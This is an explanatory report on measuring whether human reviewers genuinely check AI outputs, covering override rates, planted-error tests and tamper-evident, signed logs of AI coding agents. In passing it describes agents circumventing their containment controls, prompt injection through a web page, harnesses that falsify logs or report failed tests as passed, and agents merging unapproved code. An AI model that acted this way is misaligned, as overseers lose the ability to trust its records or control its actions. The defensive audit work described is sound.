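*Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* (Rule, Melnick and Apathy, 2022) reviewed 102 studies based on such logs. Only eight reported checking their measures against another source, such as screen recordings or people's own accounts. Definitions of active use also varied so much that the same behaviour could produce very different times. Epic and Cerner, in the table below, make health-record software.

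| Definition of active use | Three minutes of reading without touching the mouse or keyboard |
|---|---|
| Epic: less than 5 seconds between clicks or keystrokes | Almost nothing |
| Cerner: actions less than 45 seconds apart, or enough typing, clicking or mouse movement in a minute | Almost nothing |
| Some researchers: pauses of less than 5 minutes | All three minutes |

All three definitions would give the same results even if the doctor had spent the three minutes in the corridor. Loose definitions count time when the doctor is away as reading, but making them stricter excludes careful reading.

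Comparisons with direct observation are more encouraging for long activities. Yan, Husby and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool*, sent observers to 101 appointments with nine doctors. Times calculated from the logs differed from the observers' times by less than 0.8 minutes. Some of this agreement is to be expected, because the researchers used the observations to adjust their calculations and to fill in "black holes", such as the time between a doctor entering the room and logging in.

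An error of 0.8 minutes hardly matters for a 20-minute appointment, but it equals the entire 48 seconds that the bank clerk in the loan example had the case open. In a children's intensive care unit, researchers compared logs with screen recordings and found only about 45 seconds of active use in each logged minute. Logs this accurate are good enough to estimate a doctor's workload, but not to decide whether a clerk read one application.

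Even perfectly accurate reading times would not show whether clinicians had really reviewed the drafts. Neither the San Diego nor the Stanford study planted errors in the drafts, so neither can show whether the clinicians who read for longer caught more mistakes.

Counting what reviewers look up may be more informative than timing them, because recorded reading time keeps rising when a reviewer steps away. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI model checks short financial briefs, some with one wrong figure inserted. The experimenters measure the model's effort by how many lines it looks up in the companies' original statements, and nine lookups cover everything. The experiment is not direct evidence about people, but a bank could similarly count how many of the facts behind a refusal a clerk compared with the applicant's documents.

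### Coding agents and the 97% approval rate

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave the figure as 93%. The company argues that a rate this high suggests many people approve commands without reviewing each one.

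A high approval rate alone is weak evidence that users approve commands without reviewing them, because most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve nearly all of them. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, so they do object in some situations. But a plan contains more to disagree with than a single command, and a user may reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

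The approval rate also leaves out prompts that users have switched off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A log of approvals would omit the commands that such a rule let through, although the decision to write the rule may have mattered more than hundreds of individual approvals.

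### One override rate, two very different departments

An approval rate of 97% is a rejection rate of 3%, and the same difficulty affects any override rate. If an AI system errs in a share *e* of cases, and reviewers catch a share *d* of its errors and never reverse a correct output, the override rate is

$$e \times d$$

Two invented departments, each handling 10,000 loan decisions, show why this number is ambiguous.

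| | Careful department | Careless department |
|---|---|---|
| Share of outputs that are wrong | 2% | 9% |
| Wrong outputs | 200 | 900 |
| Share of errors the clerks catch | 90% | 20% |
| Overrides | 180 | 180 |
| Override rate | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Errors that reach applicants | 20 | 720 |

The careless department lets through 36 times as many errors, but a regulator who saw only the override rates could not tell the departments apart.

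Real reviewers also reverse some correct outputs. If they do this in a share *f* of the cases the AI gets right, the override rate becomes

$$e \times d + (1 - e) \times f$$

Clerks who reversed 1.8% of recommendations at random to meet a target would also have a 1.8% override rate, however good or bad the model was.

The ICO's *Human review*, part of its guidance on auditing AI, tells organisations to log overrides with the reasons for them. An auditor can use the reasons to check whether each override was correct, and so count the errors that clerks caught. The log doesn't reveal the errors they missed, because those look like any other approval.

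### Errors whose number is known

A tester who plants errors can count the ones reviewers miss as well as the ones they catch. If a bank plants 100 wrong recommendations and its clerks catch 70, the estimated detection rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of roughly 60% to 78%.

The bank can combine the catch rate for planted errors with its ordinary override rate to estimate how many real errors clerks miss. If clerks catch 70% of planted errors and reverse 1.8% of real recommendations, the model is wrong in about 1.8 / 0.7 = 2.6% of cases. In 10,000 decisions, that is about 257 errors, of which clerks miss about 77. The calculation assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones and that clerks reverse only wrong outputs. A clerk who rejected everything would catch every planted error, so the bank should also have someone re-examine a sample of real overrides to check the second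 assumption.

Anthropic used a planted error to test how people review commands. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study, and partway through each session the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Anthropic's automated check, which it was promoting as a replacement for manual approval, blocked 89% of the same commands.

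This is much better evidence of careless approval than the 97% figure, although testers working on a made-up project had less to lose than developers working on their own code. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is a likely explanation, but people who click quickly also get through more prompts, so those who reached 50 may have included more testers who were careless from the start.

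Airports have routinely used planted errors for years. In threat image projection, software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag and records whether the security officer spots it. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that officers at one European airport detected 88% of these images. Under EU rules, officers at many airports must retrain and pass a test before they screen bags again if they score below a minimum.

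| Test | Reviewers | Planted errors | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-drafted replies to patients | 20 doctors | 4 faulty drafts among 18 | At most 35% for each error |
| Claude Code permission prompts | 1,053 paid testers | 1 dangerous command per session | 13.6% |
| Airport baggage | Security officers at one airport | Threat images added to real X-rays | 88% |

The tasks in the table differ too much to rank the reviewers, but airport officers have some clear advantages. Looking for threats is their main task, they train for it, and they get feedback from the system on how they did. The doctors saw faulty drafts in more than a fifth of cases and still missed most of them, so frequent errors alone probably don't keep people alert.

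Airports also use the images to improve detection, because people overlook things they almost never see. A bank that regularly planted errors might therefore make its clerks more careful, as well as measuring how careful they are. A single test wouldn't have that lasting effect, and its result would be weak evidence of how clerks behaved a year later.

The organisation that runs the tests can also get the results wrong. Grover (2016), a director at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies, told the US Senate in *Aviation Security* that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had probably overstated its officers' performance in one covert testing programme. In these tests, role players tried to get prohibited items through checkpoints. Tests by an independent contractor had revealed the discrepancy, and the TSA was still looking for its cause. GAO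 also found that some airports' results from threat images never reached the national database, partly because of incompatible software. The TSA has since taken steps to improve its covert tests, according to GAO's *Aviation Security*. A bank could avoid some of these problems by having someone outside the lending department plant the errors and count the results.

### Waiting out the clock and recognising the test

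Reviewers can meet a time requirement without reading anything. If a bank rejected any sign-off given in less than 60 seconds, a clerk could open the case, look at a phone for a minute and sign off. An auditor might notice that many reviews lasted 61 or 62 seconds, but a patient clerk could vary the wait. Time requirements are more useful for choosing which cases to question than for proving that a review took place. Planted errors are harder to cheat this way because waiting doesn't reveal which recommendation is wrong.

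A clerk might still recognise a planted error as a test. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 officers to rate 600 threat images, and their ratings imply that 34% of such images look unrealistic. A gun might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie on top of a small purse where no attacker would put it. The share was 65% for images placed on loose items in trays and 8% for those placed on bags.

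This objection matters less than it seems. Even if officers caught every unrealistic image, they must have caught (88 − 34) / 66, or about 82%, of the realistic ones to reach 88% overall. The objection would be much more serious if they had caught only 40% of the images, because almost all of those could have been unrealistic.

The best planted errors are probably the AI system's own past mistakes, because they look like real outputs. But they test only for kinds of error that someone has already discovered, so reviewers can score well and still approve an unfamiliar kind of error every time. At the drug company whose AI tool never gave one site a "high" risk rating, nobody could have planted that error before the periodic review found it.

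A planted error can also harm someone if the reviewer misses it. In Anthropic's experiment, the software changed only the words on the screen, so approving a dangerous command had no effect. A bank that put a false refusal in a real applicant's file would need a similar safeguard, such as holding the letter until the software had removed the false refusal and a clerk had properly decided the case. Using invented applicants avoids this danger, but clerks may realise they are fake if they have no credit history or an address that doesn't exist.

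The bank must also label the planted cases in its log, or someone may later mistake a false refusal for a real decision. The clerk must not see the label until after signing off.

### Monitoring the people who review

Recording reading times, overrides and detection scores also monitors the clerks, so under the GDPR an employer needs a lawful basis, must tell staff and may collect only the data its purpose requires. National labour law can add requirements. In Germany, for example, works councils have a right of co-determination over technical equipment meant to monitor employees' behaviour or performance.

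Tests can still work when staff know about them. Anthropic's testers knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour, and airport officers know that threat images exist. A bank could announce that it plants errors without revealing which ones or when. The ICO's audit guidance lists "mystery shopping" as an option, in which an organisation deliberately gives reviewers misleading information to make sure their input is meaningful.

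Planted errors may also be less intrusive for staff than continuous monitoring. If a bank uses 100 test cases to measure how well its clerks detect errors, it has less need to record every mouse movement, and it can report the result for the whole department without naming anyone.

Departmental results are also more precise than results for a single clerk. If one clerk catches 14 of 20 planted errors, the estimate is again 70%, but the 95% interval runs from about 48% to 85%. Narrowing it to the range for 100 errors would take 200 working days if the clerk handles 100 cases a day and one in 200 is planted. Disciplining a clerk over a few missed errors would often mean punishing bad luck.

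A low score may also be the employer's fault. The ICO tells organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload, and the drop in detection after 50 prompts suggests why. If a department's clerks catch most planted errors in the morning and few in the afternoon, giving them fewer cases would probably help more than warning them.

### Asking for the reviewer's answer first

All of these traces come from people who have already seen the AI's answer. A bank could instead hide the model's recommendation until the clerk has recorded a decision. The loan log might then look like this invented example:

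```
10:41:17  case=88213  operator=clerk-07  event=CASE_OPENED  model_output=HIDDEN
10:44:30  case=88213  operator=clerk-07  event=OWN_ANSWER   answer=GRANT
10:44:31  case=88213  event=OUTPUT_SHOWN  output=REFUSE
10:45:02  case=88213  operator=clerk-07  event=FINAL_ANSWER  outcome=REFUSE
```

An ordinary log would show only that the clerk agreed with the model. This one shows that the clerk would have granted the loan but changed the answer within 31 seconds of seeing the recommendation. If the clerk had answered `REFUSE` at 10:44:30, the model's recommendation could not have caused that answer. Such a log is some of the best evidence available for the EDPS's test, which depends on why the operator agreed.

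The method also directly measures how much the AI decided. Suppose the clerks' first answers match the model's in 900 of 1,000 cases. In the other 100, they switch to the model's answer 90 times and keep their own 10 times. The model changed the outcome in 90 cases, or 9%, and the clerks would have reached the same result without it in 900. The override rate is 1%, which on its own could wrongly suggest that the model decided almost everything.

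Switching to the model's recommendation isn't necessarily a failure, because the recommendation may reflect a debt that the clerk overlooked. Planted errors can also show how often clerks abandon a correct answer for a wrong recommendation.

Some evidence suggests that answering before seeing an AI's advice makes people more independent, though not always more accurate. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had veterinary radiologists interpret X-rays with help from an AI system. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong.

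A clerk can also enter a first answer without reading the file. If the model refuses 80% of applicants, a clerk who always enters `REFUSE` will match it 80% of the time. Planted errors might not expose this clerk, who could catch every false approval by luck but miss every false refusal, so the tester needs to plant both kinds.

The extra work is a bigger obstacle. A clerk who decides every case before seeing the recommendation saves little time by using the model, and a doctor would have to write a whole reply before reading the AI's draft. A bank could limit the extra work by initially hiding the recommendation in only a random tenth of cases. This would let it estimate how often the recommendation changes a clerk's decision, but the other nine-tenths of applicants would have no such record.

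## Signed and tamper-evident records of AI agents' work

If a log records a clerk's own answer before the model's recommendation appears, it is good evidence only if nobody can rewrite it later. Software companies face the same problem with AI agents that write code. In April 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, which engineers then approved. *Agentic process evidence* cites that figure in arguing that companies need signed records of what their agents did. Its authors, Yuval Kainan and Carmit Hershman, work for the software company JFrog.

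### What an approved commit leaves out

A commit is a saved change to a program's code, with an author, a time and a short description. A reviewer can see which lines changed and can ask a colleague why they made the change, but can't ask an agent, because its session ends when its work does.

The commit doesn't show which model wrote the code, what instructions it received or which tools it used. If a malicious web page had given the agent extra instructions, the changed lines might still look ordinary. Two sessions can also produce the same changed lines even if the agent ran the tests in one and skipped them in the other. By Janssen's criterion, an engineer who has only those lines can't tell which session produced them.

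In March 2026, GitHub announced in *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* that each commit by its Copilot agent would link to the session's logs. The commit lists Copilot as the author and the person who assigned the task as co-author, although that person may have written only one sentence and never opened the code. According to GitHub's documentation, these commits are also signed and appear as "Verified", which a casual reader could take to mean that someone had checked the code. GitHub does not mention a fingerprint of the logs' contents, so the commit alone might not reveal whether the logs were later changed.

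### One change from prompt to release

Kainan and Hershman trace a hypothetical change made on 8 April 2026. A developer, recorded as ada@myorg.com, asks an agent to limit how often other programs can send requests to her company's order service.

1. From 08:51:02, software attached to the agent records the prompt, the agent's reasoning, each use of a tool and the agent's reply. Three sessions contribute to the change, and each has its own log.
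2. The work becomes a commit at 09:10:44. The software computes a digest of each log, a short fingerprint that changes if the log does, and lists the three digests in a statement about that commit.
3. At 09:11:02 the software creates the statement and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then detect an edit.
4. Before release, a separate program verifies the signature, checks that the statement is about the right commit, recomputes the digests and compares the fields with the company's rules. If the statement is missing or a log doesn't match its digest, the program blocks the release.

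For the last step to work, the company must configure the check to fail when the statement is missing, because GitHub treats a skipped required check as passed.

| Field | Value in the example | Compulsory? | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | ada@myorg.com | Yes | Whether she followed the agent's work |
| Reviewers | ada@myorg.com | Optional in the general format; compulsory when a developer works alongside the agent | Whether she read the code |
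| Model | Claude Opus 4.8 | No | Whether that model really ran |
| Tools | Reading files, writing files, listing the order service's routes | No | Any tool use that the software failed to capture |
| Start and end | 08:51:02 and 09:10:44 | Yes | When Ada reviewed the code, if she did |

In the example, Ada is both owner and reviewer. According to a JFrog product page, most compliance frameworks forbid people to approve their own work. A rule that compared the owner and reviewer fields would catch this. The example ends with a commit that is ready for review before the company merges it into the main program, so a colleague may still examine it, but the statement contains no evidence of a second reader.

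The field is weaker than a signature under Part 11, even as evidence of Ada's own review. A drug company's reviewer has to sign for herself, but here the software signs a statement containing Ada's address, and she need not have done anything. The sample log has entries for her prompt and the agent's actions, but none showing that she opened the finished code. A company could fill the field automatically from her login, and the release check would then find a reviewer's name even if she had never reviewed the code.

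The start and end times are almost 20 minutes apart, but they are no better evidence that she read the code than the bank clerk's 48 seconds.

Kainan and Hershman describe the system's components but do not report on their use, so there is no evidence yet of how many sessions the software would miss or whether the checks would change how engineers review code.

### How a hash chain exposes an edit

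*Agentic process evidence* relies on digests and signatures. Many other designs also chain the entries of a log together. They use a hash function, *H*, which turns data of any length into a short code. The same data always give the same code, and finding different data with that code is practically impossible. Each entry's hash covers the event and the previous entry's hash:

$$h(i) = H(h(i-1), \text{event}_i)$$

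The first entry has no predecessor, so *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the fixed word "GENESIS" in its place.

Suppose a log has three entries, and someone later changes the second from "tests failed" to "tests passed". The hashes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Event | Original hash | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent changes the order service | `a41f` | `a41f` |
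| 2 | Tests failed, edited to "tests passed" | `7c09` | `51d8` |
| 3 | Ada approves | `e2b6` | `0f3a` |

If the forger changes only the words in entry 2, the entry no longer matches its stored hash, `7c09`. If the forger also replaces that hash with `51d8`, entry 3, Ada's approval, no longer matches its own hash, `e2b6`, because the system computed `e2b6` from `7c09`. To hide the change, the forger must also recompute every later hash.

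Someone who controls the whole log can do that in moments, and the new chain will pass every check. Only a person who had kept the old final hash, `e2b6`, somewhere else would notice. *BioFirewall* (2026), a design for screening AI agents' work on genomes, acknowledges that its own chain reveals accidental damage and tampering by outsiders but not a rewrite by the administrator, who controls both the log and the program that verifies it.

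### Deleting an entry or a whole record

If someone deletes entry 3 instead, entries 1 and 2 still form a valid chain, which looks exactly like a log that ended before Ada approved anything. *BioFirewall* therefore lets a verifier compare the log with a final hash and entry count stored separately.

A deleted statement in Kainan and Hershman's system is harder to notice, because the statements aren't chained together, so removing one leaves the others intact. The check would block a commit without a statement before release, but after release an investigator would need an independent list of the statements that once existed. A company could number the statements in sequence and have an outside party record the latest number.

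Such a list doesn't help if a session was never logged. If Ada's software had captured only two of the three sessions, the statement would still have cited two logs with correct digests and a valid signature. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes another design for logging agents, which guarantees only the integrity of the events it records. Completeness is explicitly not a goal.

Companies must sometimes delete data, for example under the GDPR. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls what agents may do, erases the contents of old entries but keeps their digests and the outcomes of decisions, so the chain of entries can still be verified. This preserves the evidence that a decision took place but removes the material needed to check a reviewer's reasons, as deleting a job candidate's CV would.

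### Valid seals on false records

A valid signature shows that someone with the signing key signed this exact content, and a valid hash chain shows that nobody has changed it since, provided that someone independent kept the final hash. *Bounded Loops* (2026) notes that "an authenticated self-report is still a self-report". Neither the signature nor the chain shows that the entries were true when the software wrote them, that nothing is missing, or that a reviewer read anything.

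In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a coding harness falsify its own log as it ran. A harness is the software that runs an agent, calls its tools and usually writes its log. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model never wrote. The harness's hash chain still passed verification in all 28 runs.

Logs can also be incomplete without any sabotage. The researchers ran an unmodified copy of SWE-agent, a widely used harness, and in 19 of 28 runs its logs omitted tool calls that the model had made. SWE-agent rejected some of the model's replies, such as those containing several calls, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. The researchers also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

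Reading the logs closely was a poor way to detect alterations. When the researchers made one change to each of 115 records, panels of three people flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals. The AI model that flagged the most altered records flagged 85% of them, but also 42% of the originals.

Comparing each log with a separate ledger worked far better. The researchers recorded the traffic between harness and model, and the programs the harness ran, in a ledger that the harness couldn't change. On one set of runs, using rules they had fixed in advance, the comparison exposed 64 of 66 alterations with no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. In another test, the harness reported failed software tests as passed, both to the model and in its log. The comparison exposed all 11 false reports because the ledger had separately recorded how each test program ended.

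Approvals need a separate record too. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describe an invented company that says a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. For one email, the agent's log contains a user's confirmation and the mail gateway's log shows delivery. But the authorisation server, which issues the approvals that company policy requires, has no record of one for that recipient and attachment. If the server's log is complete, this email disproves the company's claim as the policy defines it. To support the claim, an auditor would need evidence covering every email, and the agent's own log isn't enough because it might omit some.

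The record of an approval must also identify what the person approved. *Guarded Commits* (2026) points out that a log entry reading "Alice approved" doesn't identify which version she approved. An engineer may review the code while the agent holds the credentials to merge it, so the agent could merge a later version or merge without her approval. The paper proposes giving those credentials to a separate program that checks the approval against the pending action before merging. The company could then prove which version Alice approved, but not that she read it.

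### Decision receipts and graded audits

*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) deals with records lost in a crash. If a system announces its decision before saving the record, a power failure in between erases the evidence. Beshane's prototype checks a request against a fixed policy and returns a signed receipt, which states whether the record had reached permanent storage.

He measured the cost on one Apple computer.

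| What the system does before answering | Median time per request | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the policy only | 0.0009 milliseconds | About 1.7 million |
| Also signs a record, without waiting for permanent storage | 0.14 milliseconds | About 27,000 |
| Also waits for permanent storage | 16 milliseconds | About 240 |

Waiting makes the system more than 100 times slower, which could matter for agents that take thousands of actions a second. The delay is trivial for human decisions. The clerk in the loan example had the case open for 48 seconds, which is 3,000 times as long as the delay.

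Receipts can also make deletion riskier for the log's owner. If Ada kept the receipt for a decision, she could challenge the company to produce the matching record. But Beshane's prototype doesn't verify the user's identity or the timestamps that other software supplies, and it can't prove that the policy or the AI model ran. He tested it with one simple text-matching policy, and no person took part in the decisions.

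In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) grade how much trust an audit based on such records deserves. They score the audit from 0 to 3 on who controls the auditor, whether the auditor and the audited system share components such as the AI model, and who could have altered the evidence. The lowest of the three scores is the audit's overall grade.

An agent's own account gets grade 0 for evidence, and an ordinary log under the provider's control gets grade 1. Grade 2 requires signed records and an outside witness who would notice if they were rewritten. Grade 3 also requires hardware that certifies which code produced the records. Beshane's prototype would probably get grade 1 because it signs its records but has no outside witness. *Agentic process evidence*, as described, would probably also get grade 1.

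Taking the lowest grade is harsh but sensible, since a log that the company could have rewritten is of little use to a regulator's auditor. The grades are less useful for comparing audits with different weaknesses. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that an internal team using the same AI model as the audited agent would find and report 5.9% of certain faults. They based that figure on assumed values, not measurements of audits, and the other assumptions they tried gave results from 2.0% to 15.7%.

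A record can have a high evidence grade and still be incomplete. One cited example is a web-checking service whose software stopped reading each page at about 8.4 million bytes. Its digests for 74 addresses that reached this limit could be accurate but cover only the beginning of each page. Similarly, a signed log of Ada's first session would be poor evidence about the other two.

Ghanem and Al-Bander also observe that Article 12 of the AI Act requires automatic logging but not tamper-evidence. In the text published by the European Commission, none of the article's three paragraphs concerns signatures, hashes or protection against alteration. A bank would comply with the wording even if its credit model wrote its log to an ordinary database that any administrator could edit.

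### Who should keep the log

A bank under investigation would want its log to show that clerks reviewed every refusal, so it is a poor choice as the log's only keeper. Suppliers can have a similar conflict of interest. GitHub makes the Copilot agent and provides its session logs, so a customer who blamed Copilot for a faulty change would depend on GitHub for much of the evidence. JFrog plans to store signed records of agents' sessions in its own registry. If another company made the agent, JFrog has less at stake in what any one session shows, but it sells the registry to the companies whose conduct the records describe.

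Because agents have sometimes circumvented the controls meant to contain them, the log and the signing key should be out of the agent's reach.

If the person using the agent keeps the log, the conflict of interest shifts to that person. In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) argues that people are entitled to a complete record of what agents do on their computers, and has built software to keep one. The software protects the record from the agent, but a user with full control of the computer can stop the software and rebuild the log. The record would help a freelancer understand what an agent had done, but a client who suspected the freelancer of delivering unreviewed work would have little reason to trust it.

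Zhao and colleagues recommend that companies name a second writer, such as the mail gateway in the email example, for every important kind of action. A gateway run by another department helps when only the agent's team is under suspicion, but much less when the whole company is. The AI model's provider may be a better source. Dai and colleagues retrieved a provider's copies of 708 calls, and every one matched their own ledger exactly. But a provider has its own interests if the model caused the harm, and its copies don't show whether an engineer opened the finished code.

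A company can also deposit hashes of its log with an outsider. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes recording them on a blockchain outside the control of whoever runs the agent, and notes that a trusted timestamping service could serve a similar purpose. The outsider never sees the log's confidential contents, but can't restore them if the company loses the log.

Deposited hashes could also make planted-error tests more credible. Before a test, a bank could add a long random number to its list of planted errors, so that nobody could guess the list from its hash, and then deposit the hash. When the bank later published the list and the number, anyone could confirm that it hadn't dropped the errors its clerks missed. It would also need to deposit the hash of the clerks' answers before anyone marked them. The outsider should count the tests, because otherwise the bank could run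 ten and publish only the best result.
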